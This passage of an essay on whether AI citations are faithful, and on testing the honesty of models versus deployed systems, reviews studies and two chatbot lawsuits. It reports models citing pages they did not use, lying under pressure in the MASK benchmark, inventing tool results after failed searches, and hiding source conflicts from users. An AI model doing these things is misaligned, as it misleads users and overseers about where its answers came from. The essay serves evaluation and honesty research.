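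The page clearly supports the answer, but the model may have answered from its weights and added the link afterwards. It might tell a visitor that it used the page whether or not it did.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Most work on citations concerns support, which is the easiest of these to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, where the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *GenProve* (2026) trains models to name the source sentences that support each sentence of an answer. The paper calls this provenance, but a source sentence can support an answer without helping to produce it.

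Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate the two ideas. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if it meets three conditions:

1. The document was among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and one of its documents states this. If the model took the answer from that document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answered from its weights and then looked for a document that agreed, it may cite the same document, but the citation is correct without being faithful. They call this *post-rationalization*. The two answers look identical, so a reader can't tell them apart by following the link.

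*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case where a model's citations were correct but didn't match the documents that influenced its output. The model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the right two documents. The experimenters then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the list of citations. Because a change in the list alone counted, this doesn't show that all seven affected the answer.

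To test for post-rationalization more directly, Wallat and colleagues copied a short phrase from a model's answer into a document that gave no real evidence for it, then asked the question again. A model that cites what it used should ignore the added phrase. Cohere's Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

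Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control that the original lacked, in which the model saw the same documents without the added words. The control mattered most for documents that the model already cited elsewhere. Counting any citation of such a document gave a rate between 79% and 90%, but the model also cited every one of these documents in the control, so the high rates came from how the experimenters chose the documents.

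Their main test added four words to a passage that the search had returned and the model hadn't cited. The citation moved to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. In one case the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the experimenters added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

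Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3 percentage points worse on the web questions. This makes sense, because the rewards didn't depend on whether the model cited the right passage. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty whenever a citation follows planted words. The test gave the agents fixed passages, so they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

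Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of these results. The model was instructed to answer only from the passages, and after the edit the cartoon summary did contain the words, so the model may have been following instructions. Even if the citation moved because the model was matching words, the answer could still have come from the article about Ledger. The test shows that some citations are shallow, but it doesn't show that the answers came from the model's weights.

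### Changing the value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answers came from by changing the retrieved text. In the museum example, the assistant has answered 5 pm for Friday, the time given in both its weights and the page. The experimenters would replace 5 pm with 6 pm everywhere in the retrieved passages, including the titles, and ask again. If the model now answered 6 pm, it depended on the passages. If it still answered 5 pm, it used its weights. They discard cases where the model gives both values or neither, and exclude questions that contain the value, since the model could read it there.

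They ran this on 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and changed numerical values such as dates. The table shows how many of the claims they could classify came from the weights and how many of those still had a citation.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from the weights | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% |
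| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% |

The four larger models cited claims from the passages at almost the same rate, between 93% and 98%, so a citation was almost no evidence of where a claim came from. These models had the relevant passages in their context, unlike GPT-4o-mini when it bypassed an index. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but Llama had a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice its size, so size isn't the only factor.

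In one case, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the true year, 1977, but cited three of those passages. In another case, it wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, because the edited passages gave that date. Only the iPhone citation is faithful by the definition above, though most people would prefer the correct answer about the film.

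The results also depend on how far the experimenters moved the dates:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used above) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to fall back on its weights when the claim on the page is absurd. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible claims, which makes their figures harder to interpret as a measure of provenance. Wallat and colleagues allow that a model that cited a document faithfully may still turn to its memory if someone alters that document. Similarly, a tourist who copied a cathedral's date from a guidebook might reject a misprinted edition that put the date two centuries later, and this wouldn't show that she hadn't used the guidebook. The figures for small changes are therefore the best estimates,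 and even they may be somewhat high.

The measured rate also depended on other details of the method. In an earlier version, the experimenters forgot to edit the titles of passages, and the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was 18.7% instead of 8.2%. The same model's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four. When three people judged 120 of the largest Qwen model's answers, the automatic label matched their majority verdict for 83% of the answers that had one. In most of the disagreements, the people attributed the answer to memory and the method attributed it to the passages, which suggests an error in the opposite direction from the tourist's.

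The test only covers claims with a number in them. About 70% of answers in the main set had a suitable number, but only 17% and 22% did in two other sets, where the experimenters found four and three claims from the weights, respectively. They also tested no model above 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their methods for detecting claims from the weights need access to a model's probabilities, but the substitution test doesn't, so anyone who controls the passages could run it on a much larger model.

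### Detecting the source without editing the page

Asking every question again with false pages would slow down a working product, so Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods that don't need a second answer. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random claim from the weights as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

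The usual method of checking citations, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports a claim, averaged 0.51. This score is partly evidence that the checkers were weak. The experimenters had removed the true value from every passage, so a model that answered 5 pm would have cited a page that gave 6 pm. A good checker would have caught the contradiction, but these missed it. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the score to the problem itself, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their argument doesn't explain this result, but it is a good one about ordinary retrieval. When the model's weights and the page both give 5 pm, even a perfect checker can't tell which one the model used.

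The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, at the exact point where the value appears. One of them used *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 95% without the museum's page and 99% with it. The page has hardly reduced the model's uncertainty, so the model could probably have answered without it. If the probability rises from 20% to 99%, the page made a large difference. This method averaged 0.79 across the six models. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered the score to about 0.7, because most words in a sentence have nothing to do with the disputed value. Measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than chance on five of the six models, because once the page is in the context, the model gives the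 answer a high probability whether or not it could have answered without the page.

For the same reason, even the best method has a serious weakness. It detects whether the model already knew a claim, but a model can know something and still take it from a passage it was given. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.65 when the experimenters looked only at claims the model could have made without any passages.

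They then asked whether it would be worth warning readers about suspicious citations. Let p be the share of warnings that are right, and let c be the cost of missing a claim from memory, compared with a cost of 1 for a false warning. A right warning saves c and a wrong one costs 1, so the average gain per warning is

pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1.

This is positive only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c). If a missed warning and a false one are equally bad, more than half the warnings have to be right. No model got more than 45% right, so the warnings would leave readers worse off. But a false warning only makes someone check a sound citation, while a missed warning leaves them misled about the evidence, so it seems fairer to count a miss as worse. If a miss is three times as bad, warnings reduce the total harm by 32% for the largest Qwen model. For the other five models the reduction is less than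 8%, and for three of them it is zero.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's internal states instead of its predictions. They run the model with and without a document and record the list of numbers that represents its state at several layers. For each layer, they calculate

score = (h_with − h_without) · v

where h_with and h_without are the two states and v is a direction in which the states tend to differ. A simple classifier then uses the scores from all the layers. Across nine models with up to 32 billion parameters, it scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Methods that used only the probability of the document's text scored at most 0.60.

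However, the classifier detects whether the document was probably in the model's training data, and Yu and colleagues stress that it can't determine which source the model used for a given answer. A model that saw the museum's page in training may still take the closing time from the copy in its context. Part of the result may also reflect differences between older and newer text, because in the main tests the documents from training were Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 and the others were from after January 2018. Choosing passages on similar topics made little difference to the scores, but it wouldn't remove this difference in age. On another benchmark the scores fell to chance, which Yu and colleagues attribute to how its documents were selected.

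### When the weights and the document disagree

On Thursdays the museum's page and the model's weights give different answers, so the model's answer is evidence of which source it used. Early experiments on such conflicts had very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept the answer from their weights 47% of the time, with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed the document 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the false evidence. Longpre's team swapped one name for another in a passage, while Xie's used fluent text written to support the false answer. The amount of evidence also matters. In another study, models given 50 to 100 passages kept their own answer less than 3.6% of the time.

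Newer models are still vulnerable to plausible falsehoods. The same paper reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it could answer from its weights fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it received convincing documents that contradicted its answers.

Following a retrieved page that contradicts a model's training would be less of a problem if the model told the user about the conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave frontier and open-weight models documents that conflicted with what they had learned in training, and only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. GPT and Claude stuck with the answer they had learned in training more often than the other models did, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, so they sometimes left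 out information the user needed even though they had it.

All the models were more likely to mention a conflict when they kept their own answer. They tended to explain why they rejected a document, but often gave the user no warning when they accepted a false one over what they had learned in training. The conflicts in a set of psychology questions misled the models most, and the models also reported these conflicts least.

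In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the largest Qwen model sometimes did better. When edited passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it repeated the date but added that the dates looked too high and might be errors. In about a quarter of all its cases, it objected to the source and gave the value from its weights. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once, and the smaller ones never did.

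Developers can make a model rely more on documents from the start of training. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that had access to search during its main training. It was worse than comparable models at answering without documents, but better at predicting whatever answer the documents supported, including false ones. A model like this should produce fewer unfaithful citations because it has less knowledge in its weights that could conflict with a document. It would also be more likely to repeat a document's errors.

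### What a model's own report is based on

An assistant could also tell the visitor which source it used, if it were able to. Ranjan and colleagues adapted a test from psychology to find out whether models can recognise their own words. On some trials a model received a pair of words and repeated the second, while on others it received only the first word and made up the second. It then had to identify whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

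When the question came straight after the pair, all six models recognised every word they had made up. They did worse on words they had received, and one small model got only 48% of these right in one version of the test. Many of these errors began when the model failed to repeat the word correctly.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. They now did better on words they had received (66%) than on words they had made up (48%). Without feedback, the difference was larger (76% and 38%). Ranjan and colleagues connect this to Johnson and Raye's theory that perceived things leave more detailed memories.

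A simpler explanation is that the models guessed "from outside" more often. A model that always gave this reply would score 100% on one kind of word and 0% on the other. The average of 66% and 48% is 57%, slightly better than chance. Without feedback, most of the models could hardly tell the two kinds apart, though Llama 3.3 70B clearly could. One version of Gemma 3 misidentified all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. The models' stated confidence also didn't predict whether they were right.

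This could matter in a long conversation, where an assistant that guesses 5 pm early on might later treat the time as something the visitor told it. But the experiment compared a model's words with a user's, and Ranjan and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to retrieved documents.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters report the source of their answers. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question and then said whether the answer came from "context" or "knowledge". For example, a model asked for the capital of France answered Paris and reported "context" if the document named the capital, but "knowledge" if the document was about snow on the hills.

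The model might produce this report by rereading the document and checking whether it matches the answer. A model stores intermediate results for every token and refers back to them as it continues. To test whether the model was rereading, the experimenters let it answer, replaced the stored results for the document with those for a different one, and then asked about the source. The report never changed, although the model could quote the new document correctly.

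Next they left the document alone and replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. The report changed every time. For example, a model that had read about snow and answered Paris reported "context" after it received the stored results from a run where the document named Paris. Its report therefore depended on a trace left while it was answering, much as people, in Johnson and Raye's theory, use traces of how a memory was formed.

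The trace also seems connected to which source the model uses. In the two smaller models, the experimenters altered the trace while the model was answering, always in the direction opposite to the instructions. Pushing towards memory switched 71% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's, and pushing towards the document switched 85% and 73%.

This is the best evidence here that models have something like source monitoring, but it doesn't show that their reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model initially gave the expected report. They also can't tell whether the trace records that the model *used* the document or only that a document with the answer was available. These models have already learned that Paris is the capital of France, so a report of "context" may mean only that the document matched what they had learned.

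*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) suggests that models can wrongly credit a passage with influencing their answers, and that training can reduce this error. Experimenters asked a model whether a passage had influenced its answer, then checked the reply against what the model answered without the passage. The untrained model credited the passage 98% of the time when it had influenced the answer, but also 65% of the time when it hadn't. After training on comparisons of this kind, models credited influential passages slightly less often (86–92%) and other passages much less often (21–38%). With the two kinds of case weighted equally, accuracy rose from about 67% to somewhere between 74% and 86%.

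These figures come from multiple-choice questions. A second benchmark had too few influential passages to score. Training a model only to report whether a user's suggestion had influenced it made it worse at reporting the influence of passages. It then credited an influential passage only 15% of the time. A model that learns to report one kind of source accurately won't necessarily do so for another.

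### Claims with two sufficient sources

All of this assumes that an answer came from one place. On Fridays the weights and the page both give 5 pm, and either would have been enough. If we removed the page, the model would still answer 5 pm. If we could remove the fact from the weights, the model would read 5 pm from the page. A simple test of causation counts something as a cause only if the answer would have been different without it. By that test, neither the weights nor the page caused the answer. The objection is that something must have caused it, so the question of where it came from may have no single answer. Inga would be in the same position if she remembered the museum's address and also read it in her notebook on the way out.

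This isn't a rare problem. Abbas and colleagues checked which values their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce without any passages. Combining this with the substitution test gives four groups of claims:

| After the value in the passages changes | Without any passages | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the passages | Can't give the original value | 199 |
| Follows the passages | Gives the original value | 191 |
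| Keeps the original value | Gives the original value | 29 |
| Keeps the original value | Can't give the original value | 6 |

In the 191 cases, 45% of the total, either source would have been enough. Different tests give opposite results for these claims. Removing the passages indicates that they made no difference, while changing the value indicates that they determined the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* trained its models to meet the removal standard.

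The objection is right that these 191 claims have no single source, but the tests are still useful because they measure different things. Someone who follows a link usually wants to know whether the answer would have changed if the page had been different. It would have changed for the 191 claims, so those citations are useful even though the model could have made the claims without the page. The answer would have stayed the same for the 29 claims that also came back without the passages, so their citations give a false impression of why the model answered as it did.

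The objection is stronger against treating the substitution test as a record of how the model first answered. Changing 5 pm to 6 pm creates a conflict, and a model may handle a conflict differently from an agreement. The test shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, but there may be no further fact about which one it used when they agreed.

The models in Afendulev and colleagues' experiment had to choose between "context" and "knowledge", so they couldn't report a case like this. A better question would allow "both", and developers could check that reply by running the model once with the page removed and once with the time changed. Even then, a visitor might not have two independent pieces of evidence. If the model learned the Friday hours in training from an older copy of the same page, a mistake that the museum never corrected would appear in both sources.

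## Holding the model or the whole system to a standard of honesty

Whether an assistant is dishonest when it cites a page it didn't use depends on what the assistant takes to be true. *Honesty* means saying what one takes to be true, while *accuracy* means being right. A guide who trusts an out-of-date leaflet is honest but inaccurate. A guide who tries to send a visitor to the wrong door but points to the right one by mistake is accurate but dishonest.

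Whether a statement is true can depend on whether the speaker is the model or the deployed system. Suppose a search returns nothing and the model writes "The museum's page says 7 pm", but the software replaces this with "I couldn't find the hours" before the visitor sees it. The model's statement was false, but the system's was true.

It is harder to say what a whole system takes to be true than to say this of a model. One workable answer is whatever information guides the rest of the system's behaviour. If the booking software sells Thursday tickets up to 8 pm while the assistant tells visitors 5 pm, the system's answer conflicts with the time it acts on. The conflict could still be an accident, because a lie also requires intending visitors to believe the false time. For a deployed system, we would usually look for that intention in the people who run it.

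### Four cases

In the simplest case, the museum's page gives the closing time as 8 pm, the model accepts it and the visitor reads "8 pm". Both the model and the system are honest. If the director has decided to close early and the staff haven't updated the page, the answer is wrong, but both are still honest. A test of honesty shouldn't penalise either of them for the staff's oversight.

Suppose the company running the assistant also sells evening tours. It changes the closing time from 8 pm to 5 pm in its stored copy of the page so that visitors will book a tour. The model reads the copy and answers 5 pm. The model is sincere, but the company is deceiving the visitor, and the system fails the standard of honesty because the altered page is part of it. If an outsider had planted the false time, the company might be guilty of poor security but not of dishonesty. The model could also share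 some blame if the copy still mentioned a last entry at 7:30 pm, since a careful reader would notice the conflict. But that would be carelessness, because the model would still be giving the time it took to be true.

The case of the search that returned nothing is the reverse. The model claimed to have read a page that it never received, and a checking program compared the claim with the log of tool results and blocked it. The system was honest on this occasion because the visitor was not misled. But if the model had registered the empty result, it was dishonest, just as an accountant who invents a figure is dishonest even if an auditor catches it.

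In the last case, every part works as its designers intended. The model writes, correctly, "The museum closes at 8 pm. Last entry is at 6:30 pm." To save space on phones, a display program shows only the first sentence. A visitor who reads it arrives at 7 pm and can't get in. No component produced a falsehood, but the system misled her. The people who joined the parts together were negligent in not checking the result. If they learn about the problem and leave it because it sells tickets, they are being dishonest.

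If tested alone, the model would pass in the second and fourth cases, where visitors are misled, and fail in the third, where they aren't.

### What a model says under pressure

To test a model for honesty, one has to find out what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 scenarios for this purpose, each built around a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For each scenario, they did the following:

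1. They gave the model a task that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release in which the truth would be inconvenient.
2. They separately asked the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions.
3. They had a second model convert each reply into a definite value, or record that the reply didn't commit to one.
4. They compared the values. If the replies without pressure agreed, they counted as the model's belief, B. If the statement under pressure, S, differed from B, they counted a lie.

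Accuracy is a separate comparison between B and the truth. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accurate beliefs | Lies under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 44.5% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6% | 21.5% |

Llama 2 knew far less than GPT-4o but lied about half as often, partly because, by this definition, a model can't lie about a fact if it has no settled belief about it. When Ren and colleagues excluded such cases, larger models still tended to lie more, but the relationship was weaker. These models are old now, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

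Testing each scenario only once also understates the problem. When Ren and colleagues ran each scenario ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once in 42.1% of the scenarios. This higher figure is more relevant to an assistant that answers the same question for thousands of visitors, because it has many chances to lie.

The benchmark counts only false statements, so a model that knew about the 6:30 pm last entry and left it out to please its operator would pass.

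### Which belief counts once the model has read a page

Ren and colleagues mostly avoided this question. They excluded prompts that offer new evidence, because these might change what the model believes. In one group of scenarios, however, the instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. For those scenarios, they treated the supplied facts as the model's belief without asking neutral questions.

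An assistant with retrieval is nearly always in that position. Suppose the museum's instructions add that staff like to go home early, so the assistant should discourage late visits. A tester might get these answers about Thursday:

| | No pressure | Pressure to discourage late visits |
|---|---|---|
| Without the page | 5 pm | 5 pm |
| With the page | 8 pm | 5 pm |

If the tester asks for the model's belief without the page, the model answers 5 pm. It also answers 5 pm under pressure with the page, so it passes. But this model has read the page and accepts it when it has no reason to do otherwise, so it is telling visitors something it takes to be false. The same method would also fail an honest assistant that reads the page and answers 8 pm, because that answer contradicts the belief the tester recorded without the page.

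The tester should therefore compare the two answers in the bottom row, because the model has read the same material in both cases and only one gives it a reason to lie. The answer without pressure still may not show what the model accepts, because the model may only be following instructions, like Lackey's teacher. Indirect questions, such as a request for a plan for Thursday evening, can help too.

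Treating the supplied document as the model's belief is simpler, but it works only if the model should accept the document. If the context contains two pages that give different times, or a page the model has good reason to reject, the tester has to ask the model what it believes.

Looking inside the model doesn't avoid the difficulty. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, cite evidence that a model may represent the right answer internally even when it writes a wrong one. Their method, INTRA, uses a model's internal states to estimate whether a claim is true, but they designed it to judge each claim without the surrounding context. Given "The museum closes at 8 pm on Thursdays", its estimate would presumably reflect what the model learned in training, repeating the mistake of testing the model without the page.

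### Judging honesty against the training data

Another approach judges a model's honesty against a record of what it could have learned instead of what it believes. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) propose that an honest model answers a question if its training data contain the answer and otherwise says "I don't know". They used Pythia, an older model with 12 billion parameters, because its training text is public.

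They searched that text for documents containing both the answer to a trivia question and the key names in the question. A second model then judged whether any of up to 100 documents was enough to answer it. If none was, they searched by meaning and had the model judge ten more. This produced a test set of 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. In a sample, people agreed with the judging model 82.8% of the time.

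The search revealed a weakness in an earlier method, which treats a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless the model answers it correctly every time. The training data contained answers to 94.7% of the questions that method classed as unanswerable.

However, a model can read something without coming to believe it. A person who once read the museum's hours, forgot them and now says "I don't know" is being honest, but this standard would count her answer as a failure. Conversely, if the training text gives only 5 pm as the Thursday closing time and the right answer is now 8 pm, the standard requires "I don't know". A model that says 5 pm, because that is all it ever learned, fails despite being sincere. With live search, if access to a document were enough to require an answer, a model that could search the web would have to answer almost everything, which is cognitive bloat again.

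Their experiments are more useful as a comparison of one model in several systems. Kusuma and colleagues combined a retriever, a classifier and a further round of training. The retriever searches Pythia's own training text. The classifier, trained from the same model, decides whether a document contains the answer, and the system says "I don't know" if none does. The further training teaches the model to answer from a document. The score combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of answerable questions it gets right.

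| Retrieval | Classifier | Trained to answer from documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 30.8 |
| Yes | No | No | 40.0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 46.6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 19.7 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 58.6 |

Training the model to answer from documents raised the score by 12 points with the classifier and lowered it by 20 points without it. The model had learned to treat every document it received as relevant, which was safe only when the classifier had removed the irrelevant ones. An evaluator who tested only the trained model could not have predicted both results.

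Most of the improvement is in accuracy, though. Only 594 of the test questions, about 5%, were unanswerable. The published figures imply that if the original model had refused all of these and changed nothing else, its score would have risen by less than one point. The complete system did better mainly because it gave about 5,850 correct answers instead of 3,340. It also cut wrong answers from about 7,700 to 3,470, which users would welcome. But it did so partly by declining at least 1,350 questions whose answers were in the training data, and those refusals are failures under the standard.

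### Guessing with the tools switched off

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. They tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. A grading model then sorts the answers into correct, partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The hallucination rate is

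i / (p + i + a),

or the share of the questions the model didn't get right that it answered incorrectly.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

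These rates describe models without tools. Jackson and colleagues gave the models no documents or tools in the original test, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the current 3,000-question version as run without tools too. So the 59% isn't an estimate of how often an assistant built on GPT-6.2 Astra would invent an answer when it can search.

The rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions a model got wrong or declined, not as a share of all its answers. Suppose two models each get 24 of 100 questions wrong. The first gets 60 right and declines 16, so its rate is 24/40, or 60%. The second gets 20 right and declines 56, so its rate is 24/80, or 30%. The difference matters for GPT-6.2 Astra because only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of the questions correctly.

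A wrong answer need not be a guess, though Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess. A model that is wrongly sure the museum closes at 5 pm gets the same mark as one that makes up a time, so the score doesn't distinguish sincere error from bluffing. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the model again in several ways, as Ren and colleagues did, and see whether the answer stayed the same.

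The rate may still help predict how a model behaves in a larger system because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that misjudges what it knows also uses its tools badly. Gemini 4 Argon might therefore be better than GPT-6.2 Astra at deciding when to search for the museum's hours. But the test only covers declining to answer, which is different from choosing to search.

To measure what search adds, a tester has to ask the same model the same questions with and without search. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, has separate parts for answering from memory, with a search tool and from a supplied document. But the parts use different questions, so the difference between two scores partly reflects how hard each part's questions are. Artificial Analysis penalises models for making things up in some tests that allow tools. In one set of 120 legal tasks, a serious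 fabrication reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

### When a tool returns nothing

An empty search result allows a clearer test of honesty than a trivia question does. If the model writes "I checked the museum's page, and it closes at 7 pm" after a search that found nothing, that claim contradicts the model's own context. The tester only has to confirm that the empty result was still in the context when the model wrote its answer, without finding out what the model believes about the museum. If the software had already summarised that part of the conversation, or the tool had returned an old page with no warning, the model might be sincere.

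After a failed search, the model could honestly say that the search failed and then either stop or offer 5 pm from memory. Giving 5 pm without mentioning the search would be misleading if the visitor expects the model to have looked. Claiming that the page gives 5 pm would be inventing a tool report. On a Friday, when the museum does close at 5 pm, the report would still be invented, but a test that scored only the closing time would mark the answer correct.

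OpenAI ran a related test in August 2025 by removing the images from a set of questions about charts. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both models are old, but the gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce this kind of invention. A missing image differs slightly from a failed tool, because the model gets no error message and has to detect the absence itself.

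A fair test also has to give the model an acceptable way to report failure. Artificial Analysis runs a set of office tasks in which agents have no internet connection and are told so in their instructions. An agent that concludes a task is impossible can call a tool that ends the task and records the reason. Without that option, the only way to finish might be to make something up, and the results would partly reflect the task's setup.

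The software can also make the system honest about its tools, whatever the model writes. It has its own log, so it can display "Searched the museum's site: no results" next to the answer. If the model claims otherwise, the visitor gets a contradictory message, which isn't good, but can still see that the search failed.

### Two rulings about chatbots

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. As the tribunal understood it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate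 legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

In one sense the system had the right answer, because the correct page was on the same website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Evaluators could adopt the same rule and give a system no credit for a correct answer that it stores but doesn't give the user.

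The tribunal found *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires a false statement made without reasonable care but does not require an intention to deceive. The ruling was therefore about care rather than honesty. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so we can't tell whether the chatbot received the page's text and failed to use it or never received it. A tester would want to know which happened before blaming a model.

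*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia, had the opposite result. A journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. It first replied that it couldn't open the link. When he tried again, it produced a summary that said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the lawsuit, of embezzlement. ChatGPT had not read the complaint, so the summary was an invented tool report. The court still ruled for OpenAI, partly because the product warned users about errors and the journalist soon established that the claim was false.

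The rulings don't conflict. Moffatt believed what he read and lost money, whereas the journalist didn't publish the claim about Walters. The cases also concern different legal wrongs, and neither decision binds courts elsewhere. In both, the defendant was the company behind the chatbot. A company could lose such a case even if its model is sincere, and winning doesn't show that the model avoids inventing things.

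### Testing the model, the system or both

The best reason to test the model is that many products use it. If the same model runs assistants for two hundred museums, a bank and a clinic, and it invents search results, its developer can find and correct the problem once for all of them. Testing the model also allows a fair comparison between developers. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of questions about long documents without using the providers' document-upload features, because they "sit above the model layer" and would mix product decisions into the score. It sends every model the same extracted text, with page images for models that accept them. Surge AI, which created the benchmark, sends the original PDF through each provider's upload feature. This is closer to what a customer would do, but makes it harder to tell whether a good score comes from the model or from the software that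 reads the file.

Even a test of the model's honesty depends on the instructions the model receives. Ren and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty of two small Llama 2 models by about 12% and 9%. An operator normally writes such instructions, so they are part of the deployed system. A developer can report how honest a model was under certain instructions, but an operator who writes different ones may get a different result.

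Testing the system is necessary because visitors rely on its answers, and no test of the model alone would find the altered page or the missing sentence about last entry. A better model can also make a product worse. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 failed searches a month. Its model invents a result in 80 of them, but most are crude and the checker catches 76, so 4 reach visitors. The company then switches to a model that invents only 20 results, but these are more plausible and the checker catches just 10, so 10 reach visitors, up from 4.

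A test of the finished product would miss the 76 fabrications that the checker caught. These matter if the checker breaks, or if another company uses the same model without one. The result can also go out of date quickly, since the store may change every day and the filters every month. When the product fails, the final message alone doesn't show which part to repair.

Operators can deal with much of this by keeping records at several points in the same run and making three comparisons:

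- **The stored page with the museum's live page.** This would reveal the altered closing time.
- **The model's draft with its context.** This would reveal the invented search result, even if the checker blocked it.
- **The displayed message with the model's draft.** This would reveal the missing sentence about last entry.

The second comparison should cover omitted facts as well as invented ones. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about code and was more likely to leave out key facts. A count of lies or wrong guesses would miss these omissions.

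Outside testers can rarely make all three comparisons, because they usually see only the displayed message. They can check it against the live page, which is enough to show that visitors are getting a wrong time. They need the operator's logs to find out whether the model invented the time or someone altered the store.
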